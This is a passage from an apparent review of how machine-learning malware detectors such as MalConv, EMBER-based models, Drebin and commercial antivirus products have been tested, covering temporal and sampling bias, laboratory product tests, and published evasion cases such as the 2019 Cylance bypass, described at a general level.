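| 400,000 | Public | 88.1% | 0.985 | 87.0% | 0.984 |
| 2 million | Company | 90.9% | 0.982 | 91.6% | 0.970 |
| 2 million | Public | 94.0% | 0.981 | 82.6% | 0.934 |

The n-gram detector had the higher balanced accuracy on the company's files both times. MalConv did better on the public files, and its lead became large with more training data. This is good evidence for Raff and colleagues' main claim, that a network can learn from whole programs and that its results carry over to files from another source.

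Their claim about evasion had much less support. They pointed out that changing a single byte can remove an n-gram feature, and wrote that MalConv would take considerably more work to evade. The argument is reasonable, but their published comparison includes no attack on either detector. In 2001, Schultz and colleagues had also ranked their detectors' security by reasoning about the features.

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) addressed the shortage of shared data by releasing features from 1.1 million Windows files, with 900,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. Copyright prevented Anderson and Roth from distributing the benign programs, and distributing the malicious ones was risky, so they published measurements of each file and a fingerprint that other researchers could use to look for the original. All the test files first appeared in the last two months of 2017, after the training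 files.

They also supplied a baseline detector made of boosted decision trees and compared it with MalConv, which they had trained on the original programs.

| | EMBER baseline | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.9991 | 0.9982 |
| Detection rate at a false-positive rate below 0.1% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Detection rate at a false-positive rate below 1% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

The baseline did slightly better than MalConv on every measure and trained in three hours, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. If one file in 1,000 were malicious and these rates held, about 48% of the baseline's alarms at the stricter setting would be correct, compared with 2.5% for the strings detector of 2001.

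Anderson and Roth acknowledged that EMBER was a "relatively 'easy' dataset". They labelled a file benign only if none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products, flagged it, and malicious only if more than 40 did, which left out the doubtful cases. They intended the dataset for uses that included comparing algorithms and features, studying how detectors age, making detectors' decisions easier to interpret, and researching attacks and defences. However, anyone who wanted to alter the files and check that they still worked had to find the originals first.

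Both projects studied learning from unaltered files, and shared data made their results easier to compare. It would therefore be unfair to fault either for not proving that its detector was robust, but an ROC area of 0.999 should not be treated as evidence of how a detector would perform against attackers who alter their files.

Researchers soon also used both detectors to study attackers. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), which appeared five months after Raff and colleagues' paper, targeted MalConv and took a probability of 0.5 as the line between malicious and benign. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) listed Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps as areas where well-chosen changes easily fooled recent detectors. It suggested that MalConv may have learned an accidental link between a file's label and the layout of its header, the descriptive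 block near the start. Raff and colleagues had found that about 60% of the regions MalConv relied on were in the header. They had counted this as progress because n-gram detectors took almost all their information from the header.

Publicly released models also let different groups attack the same detectors. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) used versions of MalConv and the EMBER baseline that Endgame, Anderson and Roth's company, had released. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a detector trained on a later edition of EMBER.

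## 2012–2026: flaws found in how the test data were chosen

The evasion studies showed that detectors could miss malware once someone altered it. Other researchers examined how earlier studies had collected their files and split them into training and test sets. They found that these choices could produce high scores that detectors would not match in real use, even when nobody was trying to evade them.

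Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues published an early warning, *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, in 2012. In a summary of the paper, Rossow recalls that their experiments could work well in the laboratory but do much worse in real-world evaluations, so they looked for the causes. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, sums up their advice as building data sets and handling benign software correctly, and being open about which programs were run.

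In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (2012), Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia questioned the assumption that the malware population stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call such a change concept drift. They examined more than 3,500 samples from three malware families, spanning over five years. They first removed the packing, a layer of compression or encryption that disguises a program. The code underneath had hardly changed, and retraining a classifier on newer samples made almost no difference to its accuracy. They warned that this might not be true of most malware. Their method also treated each family as a separate population, so it could not detect new families.

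Allix, Bissyande and Klein (2015) reported in *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* that training a detector on randomly selected known malware, as many studies did, gave significantly biased test results.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Suppose a collection covers 2014 to 2016, and a family of 100 closely related malicious programs first appears in June 2016. Ten-fold cross-validation puts about 90 of them in the training set each time and tests the detector on the rest. The detector does well because it was trained on near-copies of the test programs. A detector trained for actual use in May 2016 would have had no examples of the family in its training data.

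Like Cárdenas and Baras, Pendlebury (2018) argued in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations* that practices borrowed from machine learning may not suit security. The paper's example is cross-validation, which lets a detector learn from malware newer than the samples it is tested on.

Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues developed this criticism in the first version of *TESSERACT* (2019), which set three rules for a realistic test:

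- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, such as a month, the benign and malicious files must date from the same time. If the benign apps are newer, a detector can do well by recognising recent Android functions.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in use.

Allix and colleagues had already proposed a version of the first rule, and *TESSERACT* added the other two. For Android, it set the share of malware at 10%, a rough average of the available estimates.

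They then re-tested two well-known Android detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin describes each app by static features and classifies it with a linear model. MaMaDroid describes how an app's functions call each other and uses a collection of decision trees. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}}$$

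In the results below, the share of malware is the same in training and testing.

| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Training on later apps than the test apps | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
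| Training on earlier apps, all periods matched | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Drebin scored 0.91 in a setting resembling its original test, but 0.58 when all three rules were followed. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in a setting close to that of its best published result, which came from a collection with 86% malware. Its score fell to 0.83 with a realistic share of malware and to 0.32 when the data were also in chronological order.

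In the columns with 90% malware, the unrealistic mix hides this decline. Both detectors score very well there, even with the dates in order. But a program that called every app malicious would have a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.95, slightly above Drebin's 0.94. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

### Whether a better measure would have helped

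Someone who commits the base-rate fallacy misinterprets error rates that may be correct. Pendlebury and colleagues claimed that the flaws they had found, by contrast, produce misleading results whatever measure a researcher reports.

This claim is right about the timing of the files. If a detector has trained on near-copies of the test files, its detection rate is too high, and so is anything calculated from it. But the claim is too broad when applied to the proportion of malware in the test set. When the team removed benign apps at random to raise that proportion, the detection rate stayed the same, while precision rose because fewer benign apps meant fewer false alarms. A detector that catches 60% of malware and flags 2% of benign files has an F1 score of 0.67 when 10% of files are malicious and 0.75 when 90% are. Its ROC area would be the same in both tests, apart from random variation.

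Unlike the test mix, the mix of malware and benign files used in training changes the detector itself. Training on a higher proportion of malware makes a detector more likely to call a file malicious, so it catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. Researchers may therefore adjust the training mix to suit their aims, but they have to match the test mix to the real world.

### Area under time

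A single score for a two-year test doesn't show when the detector got worse. The *TESSERACT* team calculated a score for each month and then summarised the months as the area under time:

$$\text{area under time}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}+\frac{m_2+m_3}{2}+\dots+\frac{m_{N-1}+m_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the detector's scores in the first and second test periods on the chosen measure, such as F1, and $N$ is the number of periods. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results, so a detector with a perfect score in every period gets 1.

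Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, and the area under time is the mean of these, 0.65. A second detector scores 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.6. Its averages are 0.675, 0.65 and 0.625, so its area under time is also 0.65. A company that retrained every two months would want the first detector, and one that retrained only once a year would probably want the second. Since both have the same area under time, the monthly scores are still needed to choose between them.

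The area under the F1 curve over two years was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by best published score.

The neural network's lead did not last. Kan and colleagues extended the test to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training only on 2014. Cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for the network, which they call DeepDrebin. The areas for each later year were much lower:

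| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The area also has the weaknesses of the measure it summarises, and it can stay almost the same when errors change in ways many users would care a great deal about. When Kan and colleagues adjusted the training mix to improve F1, Drebin's four-year area rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, although missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409 and false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

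Retraining every month on all the new apps raised the area to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. But this required labels for 201,490 apps over the four years, about 138 a day, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions, about 42 a month, still raised the areas to 0.63 and 0.65.

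A company also needs to know when its detector has become outdated, but it can't calculate an F1 score for new files until someone has labelled them. In *Misleading Metrics*, Jordaney, Wang and colleagues proposed measuring how well each new file fits the class that the detector assigns it to, which requires no labels for the new files. For a detector trained on Android malware from 2010 to 2012, the fit was far worse on malware collected in 2014. The two sets came from different research projects, so some of the difference may be due to how each project gathered its apps.

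The decline was much milder outside Android. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on the first three months of EMBER's Windows files and got an area of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its detection rate dropped at the start of 2018, but time alone doesn't explain the drop, because EMBER's makers had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 edition. For PDFs, a detector that used Hidost's features had an area of 0.97 over ten weeks, though that may be too short for much to change.

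### Where the files came from

A test set with realistic dates and a realistic share of malware can still be biased by where its files come from. Arp and colleagues found an example in AndroZoo, the public archive that supplied the apps for both *TESSERACT* studies. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples from the archive without checking sources is likely to get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

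To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 from Google Play. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so it missed about four times as much malware. One of the five features it relied on most to recognise benign apps was the web address of Google Play. Drebin had partly learned to tell where an app came from, which was useful only while nearly all the malware came from other stores.

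Following *TESSERACT*'s rules does not remove this problem. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have adopted the rules, but that results were still very different on two widely used Android data sets covering the same period.

In *Shallow Security*, Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues (2019) ran three detectors over the benign files of a fresh Windows installation. The detectors, all trained on EMBER's 2018 edition, were MalConv, a variant of it that can count only evidence of malice, and a set of boosted decision trees built with LightGBM.

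| Files | MalConv | MalConv, evidence of malice only | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXE (programs) | 71.21% | 87.72% | 0.00% |
| DLL (shared libraries) | 56.40% | 80.55% | 0.00% |

These are false-positive rates, so MalConv flagged most of the programs that come with Windows as malware, which would make it unusable at that threshold. The slides omit the thresholds, however, and a stricter one would have reduced both false alarms and detections. The figures therefore don't establish that LightGBM is inherently better at recognising benign files.

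MalConv's results in the Windows check are still hard to reconcile with its results on the first edition of EMBER, where it caught 97.3% of malware with a false-positive rate below 1%. Either the threshold in the Windows check was much looser, or Windows's own files are very unlike the benign files in EMBER. LightGBM's perfect result covers only Microsoft's files, not the small utilities and games that people download. In 2001, Schultz and colleagues took most of their benign programs from a fresh installation of Windows and Office, so their false-positive rates had a similar limitation.

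### An audit of 30 papers

Arp and colleagues also examined how common such mistakes were. They chose 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Six were on malware detection, and the rest were on subjects such as network intrusion and finding software flaws. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements.

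| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The files do not represent those met in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some files have the wrong label |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The detector learns something unrelated to the security problem |
| Biased parameter selection | The researcher tunes settings on the test set |
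| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simpler or competing methods |
| Inappropriate measures | The scores ignore the needs of the application |
| Base-rate fallacy | The researcher misreads scores because attacks are rare |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | No realistic test, and no discussion of practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researcher does not consider attacks on the learning system |

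Every paper had at least three problems. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Laboratory-only evaluation, inappropriate threat models and inappropriate performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not count a pitfall if the authors had corrected for it or narrowed their claims. However, they had picked the papers as representative examples instead of drawing them at random, and with only six on malware, the percentages may not apply closely to that field. The percentages do show that well-regarded papers often passed peer review without a realistic test or a proper account of the attacker. Arp and colleagues consider an evaluation against attackers mandatory in security research, and in most cases they want it to assume an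 attacker who targets the specific system.

The researchers sent their findings to 135 authors whose papers they had audited and received 49 replies, which covered 13 of the 30 papers. All who replied accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and on average they named 2.77. They agreed with 63% of the findings. They saw laboratory-only evaluation as the most widespread problem, and 92% said it occurs frequently in security papers. Almost two thirds of the authors did not reply, so these figures may leave out those who objected most strongly.

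Of those who replied, 62% thought that inappropriate measures were easy to avoid, but 44% had no view either way on whether data snooping was. A researcher can change a measure in an afternoon but needs far longer to get dated files from representative sources.

### McNdroid

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the study of ageing detectors to 2025 with *McNdroid*, a collection of 858,859 Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on those from 2014, 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. (AndroZoo had too few usable apps from 2015.) These are the averages for two of the detectors, using static features:

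| Test period | LightGBM: F1 | LightGBM: ROC area | Linear model: F1 | Linear model: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The F1 scores fell sharply within a few years, while ROC area fell much less and recovered slightly in the last period. This is probably because newer malware still tended to score above newer benign apps, but the old threshold no longer separated them well. Someone who looked only at ROC area would underestimate how much the detectors had worsened. The F1 scores also varied widely from year to year, so their averages are only a rough guide.

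Combining static features with an app's behaviour and the structure of its code raised LightGBM's score for 2018–2025 from 0.36 to 0.48. Regular updates also helped, but performance still declined. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two existing update methods scored 0.96 in 2014 and 0.71 in 2018–2025.

Kamol and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has a more even mix of malicious and benign apps than many real settings, which breaks *TESSERACT*'s third rule. They also kept only apps that all three analysis methods could process, which reduced about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. If this excluded malware that resists analysis more often than other malware, the remaining apps may be easier to classify than those in use. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt the decline, because the researchers selected apps the same way for every year.

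### Attackers and ordinary change

Singh and colleagues had distinguished three kinds of change behind this drift, and only the third is meant specifically to avoid detection. Malware writers add functions and fix bugs, as any programmer does. They switch to new compilers and libraries, which alters the finished program even if their own code stays the same. They also use packers to produce many disguised copies.

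Benign software also changes in the first two ways. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call each other. They attributed this to changes in Android's programming interfaces and in how developers work. Updates to benign apps can make a malware detector less accurate even though their developers have no reason to deceive it.

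The causes of changes in malware are harder to separate. A new malware family may look unfamiliar because its developers tested it against antivirus products, or only because they wrote it with newer tools. Either can lower a classifier's score, so a falling score can't be used to estimate how many attackers adapt.

Testing a detector on later files, as Kolter and Maloof did with 291 programs, also can't measure how it would fare against an attacker who targets it. People who wrote malware in 2016 may have been trying to evade the commercial scanners of the time, but they had no reason to study a research model trained on 2014 apps.

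Results on new files and results against evasion attacks can differ widely. The detector that Kan and colleagues trained on Hidost's features barely got worse over ten weeks of new PDFs, but the attack by Xu and colleagues had evaded Hidost itself every time.

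## 2010–2026: what test scores told the buyers of deployed products

A vendor's detector runs on customers' computers and can delete or quarantine the files it flags. Mistakes that would only lower a score in a research paper can therefore cost the vendor money, and false alarms usually do so sooner than missed malware.

### McAfee's false alarm

On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software began flagging svchost.exe, a file Windows cannot run without. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, linked the error to Windows XP Service Pack 3 and warned that computers could become unusable when the software tried to clean the file. Many restarted repeatedly. Krebs on Security (2010) reported the same day that the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, had already heard from dozens of McAfee users.

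McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts, according to ITPro's *McAfee apologises as update cripples Windows XP PCs*. It still had to apologise publicly and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, pay for repairs. The company had checked the update before release, but Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* reports that McAfee admitted it had not tested the affected version of Windows together with one of its own business scanners.

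A false-positive rate would hardly have reflected the error of flagging svchost.exe. If the file had been one of a million clean test files, flagging it would have added 0.0001 percentage points to the rate, the same as flagging a game nobody plays any more.

Missed malware attracts much less attention than false alarms. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) analysed Symantec's data on program files from 100 million computers. Raff and Nicholas cite it for the 94% of files found on one machine. By 2015, 86% of known malicious files appeared on only one computer. If a scanner misses such a file, the computer's owner may never find out, and no other customer has a copy to report. A false alarm on a Windows file affects every customer with that version of Windows at once. Vendors therefore have a good reason to limit false alarms first, even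 if this means missing some malware.

### How laboratories test products in 2026

Independent laboratories test whole products, which usually contain more than a classifier. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer products, run on Windows 11 with default settings and the latest updates. The laboratory used data on what was spreading among users to collect malware until early February, and grouped similar variants so that no single program would dominate. In early March each product scanned the files with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran any malware that the scans had missed, and counted a miss if the product failed within a set time to prevent or reverse all the changes the malware made.

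These are six of the 20 results, each on 10,000 malicious files:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Blocked by the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |

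The offline scan most resembles the academic tests of static detectors, but it poorly predicts a product's final result. Panda missed 4,390 files offline, 1,180 online and 83 once its other defences could act on running malware.

Small differences within the last percentage point mean little. Fourteen products missed between two and nine files each, and AV-Comparatives puts them all in one group. The number of false alarms then determines the award. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware, but F-Secure missed the top award because it raised 19 false alarms. Microsoft received that award although it missed five more files than F-Secure.

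The laboratory also trims its initial test set of slightly more than 10,000 files by discarding some that every product detected, starting with the oldest. This makes the test more useful for comparing products, but the score is no longer a direct estimate of the share of circulating malware that a product stops.

False-alarm counts are harder to interpret. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that the laboratory lowers a product's award if it has more than ten false alarms, because a vendor could otherwise easily raise its malware score by flagging more files of every kind. The laboratory doesn't publish the number of clean files, so a reader can't calculate a false-positive rate. McHugh's unit-of-analysis problem also recurs, because several false alarms on one application count as one and the total therefore measures applications rather than files.

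Most false alarms in such a test are on rarely used software, because vendors quickly fix or exempt anything common. The number of false alarms is therefore weak evidence about the risk of another McAfee incident, though AV-Comparatives argues that a careless rule that flags a rare program today may flag an important one later. Some vendors dispute the results by claiming that a clean file must be malware because other vendors flag it, which the laboratory rejects as copycat behaviour. Researchers who label files by the votes of many scanners also get less reliable labels if the scanners copy each other.

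Other laboratories report similarly high scores. In May and June 2026, AV-TEST (2026) tested one product with 224 new threats from the web and email and 11,772 widespread malicious files. The product scored 100% on both, but the industry averages were 99.9% and 100%, so the result barely distinguishes it from its competitors. AV-TEST also tests for false alarms because, it says, they can disrupt work as much as malware can.

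AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 212 cases, and the laboratory warns that a product that blocks all of them will not necessarily block every threat on the web. If the cases were a random sample, a product that missed none could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Whether the testers adapt

Several of these tests imitate capable attackers. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes tests with new malware and infected emails. In its *ATP test how easily Windows can be tricked by malware*, the laboratory varies its attack techniques from one test to the next, across ten scenarios. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), an AV-Comparatives press release, describes a test of 14 business products against 50 attacks that ran from a phishing message to data theft. The testers used AI to help build their tools. Eleven products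 reached the required 92%, and AV-Comparatives does not name the other three.

New techniques make a test harder, but an adaptive attacker changes the malware in response to how a particular product reacts. The descriptions of these tests do not mention such changes. In *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), published by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry standards body, the laboratory SE Labs states that each product faced the same threats, including targeted attacks with well-established techniques.

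Giving every product the same attacks is a sensible way to compare them. An adaptive test would produce different files for each product, so the laboratory would have to equalise something else, such as the attacker's time, number of attempts and knowledge of the product. Vendors would probably argue about those limits as much as they now argue about clean files. But a laboratory could publish both results, using the common attacks to rank products and the adaptive ones to estimate how much effort it takes to evade each product.

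### Commercial products under a weak attacker

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compared four commercial antivirus products with two learned detectors, MalConv and one based on byte n-grams, on altered malware. The attacker knew nothing about the detectors' features, training data or algorithms, and in most trials could not query them before releasing the malware. The researchers chose this weak attacker because such attackers already succeed in practice.

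One trial applied up to ten randomly chosen changes, all meant to leave the program's behaviour intact, to each of 1,000 malicious programs. Another trial packed both malicious and benign files with a common tool.

| Detector | Detection, unaltered files | False-positive rate, unaltered files | Files that evaded after small changes (of 1,000) | Detection, packed files | False-positive rate, packed files |
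|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% | 3.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | between 215 and 783 | 56.5% | 0.7% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% | 0.9% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 6.2% | 215 | 95.2% | 6.6% |

AV1 detected the most unaltered malware, but small changes got more than three quarters of the files past it. AV4 had a similar false-positive rate and was much better at detecting the altered files. At these rates, AV4 would catch more malware than AV1 once about 13% of the files had been altered in this way. A buyer who compared them by detection rate on known files would have picked AV1.

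The learned detectors did very well in this trial, but they also flagged 8% to 9% of benign files, far more than a vendor could accept. That gave them an advantage, because a detector that flags files so readily is usually harder to evade. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the changes moved both detectors' scores by less than 1% on average. A stricter threshold would have made them miss more unmodified malware, but small changes would still have had little effect on most files. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that vendors write narrow signatures to avoid false alarms, and that a small change to a file can therefore stop them from matching. If so, the pressure to avoid costly false alarms like McAfee's also makes products easier to evade.

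The learned detectors did worse on packed files. They still caught most of the malware, but flagged a quarter to a third of the benign programs, probably because most of the packed files in their training set were malicious. Three of the commercial products caught less malware, without a comparable rise in false alarms. AV4 improved slightly, perhaps because it could unpack the files.

In a third trial, the researchers searched each malicious file for the region that most affected the n-gram detector, then overwrote it. The region was usually under 0.5% of the file. Only 0.13% of the altered files evaded that detector, and MalConv's results also barely changed. All four products detected fewer files, and AV1's detection fell the most. The researchers did not establish that the altered files still worked, so the trial is better evidence of how the detectors classify files than of the attacks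 a customer would face.

In the last trial the researchers hid attack code in 13,560 benign programs. AV4 correctly changed its verdict on about 22% of them. For every other detector, the share of programs flagged rose by at most 1.2 percentage points from the share it had flagged by mistake before the code was added. When the researchers trained an n-gram detector on this type of tampering, it reached 97.6% accuracy, so the features were sufficient but the original training set had too few examples. A vendor that knows about such an attack may be able to write a signature before it can collect enough examples to train a detector.

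Fleshman and colleagues propose judging a detector's robustness by how much its performance changes from the original. This measure is useful, but it is misleading without the original figures. When the malware was packed, AV2's detection rate fell by only 8.4 percentage points and AV1's by 38.7, but AV1 still caught more of the packed malware.

The researchers put the products at a disadvantage by switching off cloud features that might have uploaded their files and by scanning files without running them, which excluded defences that watch running programs. But the vendors had probably seen much of the malware before, which would have helped the products. The trial gives good evidence that a high score on known files can depend on details an attacker can easily change, but it doesn't measure how often the complete products would have let the malware do damage.

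### Vendors' attacks on their own detectors

In the Symantec study, Li and colleagues not only counted rare files but also built a detector for them and tested it against an attacker. The data contained 80 benign files for every malicious one. The system first filtered out files that closely resembled known harmless ones, such as those that software-building tools generate in large numbers. A classifier then labeled the rest based on their names, locations, structure and the Windows functions they used. The complete system detected 92.1% of the malicious files with a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

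With 80 benign files for every malicious one, those rates mean that about 45% of alarms are correct. The labelled collection's 200,000 malicious and 16 million benign files would produce about 184,000 correct alarms and 224,000 false ones. These files are difficult to classify, and many easier ones would never reach such a detector, but the rates would still be too poor for deleting files automatically.

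The researchers considered the usual evaluation insufficient because malware authors would respond once the detector was widely deployed. They simulated attackers who could change 5% or 10% of the features to resemble benign files, choosing those that best separated the two classes. These are the ROC areas for two versions of the final classifier:

| Classifier | 5% of features changed | 10% of features changed |
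|---|---|---|
| Neural network using file names and locations | 0.857 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine using all the features | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A support vector machine is a standard learning algorithm that looks for a boundary between two classes. The two classifiers had performed fairly similarly before the attack, so the test gave the researchers a clearer reason to prefer the larger set of features than ordinary ROC areas would have.

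The complete system detected 92% of malware in tests on unaltered files. Li and colleagues simulated attacks only on its last stage, so their results do not show that the whole system would still detect 92% under attack. They also treated every feature as equally hard to change, and they altered the features directly instead of building working programs. The PDF studies found that the same changes can have different effects in a real file.

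Kaspersky has also published an attack on its own models. Such work suggests that vendors did not ignore the problem, but a company that tests itself chooses which model to attack, how much effort to allow and which results to publish. A buyer would learn more if several vendors submitted their products to the same independent test.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a company in Sydney, reported a weakness in CylancePROTECT, a product that relied heavily on machine learning. Adding certain text to a malicious file could make the product classify it as benign, without any change to the program's own code. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their claim that this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

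Published success rates for the larger set vary. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives over 83%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests produced 50%. The centre thought the difference mattered little in practice, because even at 50% an unskilled attacker would soon find a version that worked.

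BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that this was not a universal bypass, since it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added tampering checks to the code that reads features from a file, adjusted the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers' software began receiving the fix automatically on 21 July, three days after the researchers went public.

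CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the fix had removed the underlying weakness, because attackers had deceived neural networks in other fields through many different features. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception equally easy. But researchers had by then published attacks on MalConv, which gave a reason for concern beyond the analogy with other fields.

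BlackBerry then asked SE Labs to attack the repaired version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware using the original technique and others an attacker might plausibly try, and that the product detected every version. This was much closer to an adaptive test than the laboratories' ordinary comparisons, and it shows that commercial testers can run such tests.

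The announcement gives neither the number of altered files nor the number of false alarms, both of which would help in judging the fix. Evans's group had found that one retrained version of Hidost resisted more attacks but flagged 77% of a set of benign files, so a detector can appear to recover from an attack by flagging so many files that it becomes unusable. There is no evidence that this happened to Cylance, but a detection result alone can't rule it out.

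### How well the vendors' defence answers the criticism

Vendors can reasonably say that an attack on a classifier is not an attack on the whole product, because a file that evades the classifier may still be blocked when it runs. In laboratory testing, Panda's offline scan caught 56.1% of the malware, but Panda blocked 99.17% overall. Besides its classifier, CylancePROTECT had defences against malicious scripts and attacks on a computer's memory.

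It is less clear how much these layers help against an adaptive attacker. The March test used malware that nobody had altered to defeat Panda's later defences. An attacker who can test the complete product can keep changing the malware until it passes every layer, although this should take more work than evading a file scan. Ten of the 20 products in the March test used engines from just three companies, so malware that evades one engine may get past part of the defences in several products.

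Frequent updates are another advantage of deployed products over the fixed models in academic papers. Cylance's repair took days, and AV-Comparatives says that keeping some detection rules on a vendor's own servers makes it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly. But a vendor has to learn of an attack before it can respond. Skylight announced its method publicly, but a criminal with a working bypass has no reason to do so. Attackers can also test their files against each new update, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006.

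*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that academic attacks differ from what happens in practice. Many published attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a detector's score would respond to small changes in its input. Calculating them normally requires access to the model. An attack that few criminals would attempt is a poor basis for estimating how much malware a product will miss next month.

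This is a strong objection to treating an academic evasion rate as a forecast, but a weaker one to testing for evasion, because attackers also have easier methods. Fleshman's team defeated products with random changes. Skylight's researchers had to study CylancePROTECT carefully, but once they had found the text to add, an unskilled person could have reused it. Li and colleagues found that 31% of 800 malware families circulated only as files that each appeared on a single computer. Malware writers produce this variety partly to avoid signatures, although it can also be a by-product of packing or making a program difficult to analyse.

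A useful product test could start with easy changes that attackers already use, then allow the attacker more knowledge and effort. Arp and colleagues wanted researchers to consider attackers who target the specific system. Results for weaker attackers would also show a buyer how much skill it takes to make detection worse.

### What "99% detection" means to a buyer

In the March test, Trend Micro and Panda each blocked about 99% of the malware. A buyer may infer that each could stop nearly all of a varied collection of recent, common malware on an updated computer with an internet connection. But the two products differed widely in false alarms, with one raising 8 and the other 54.

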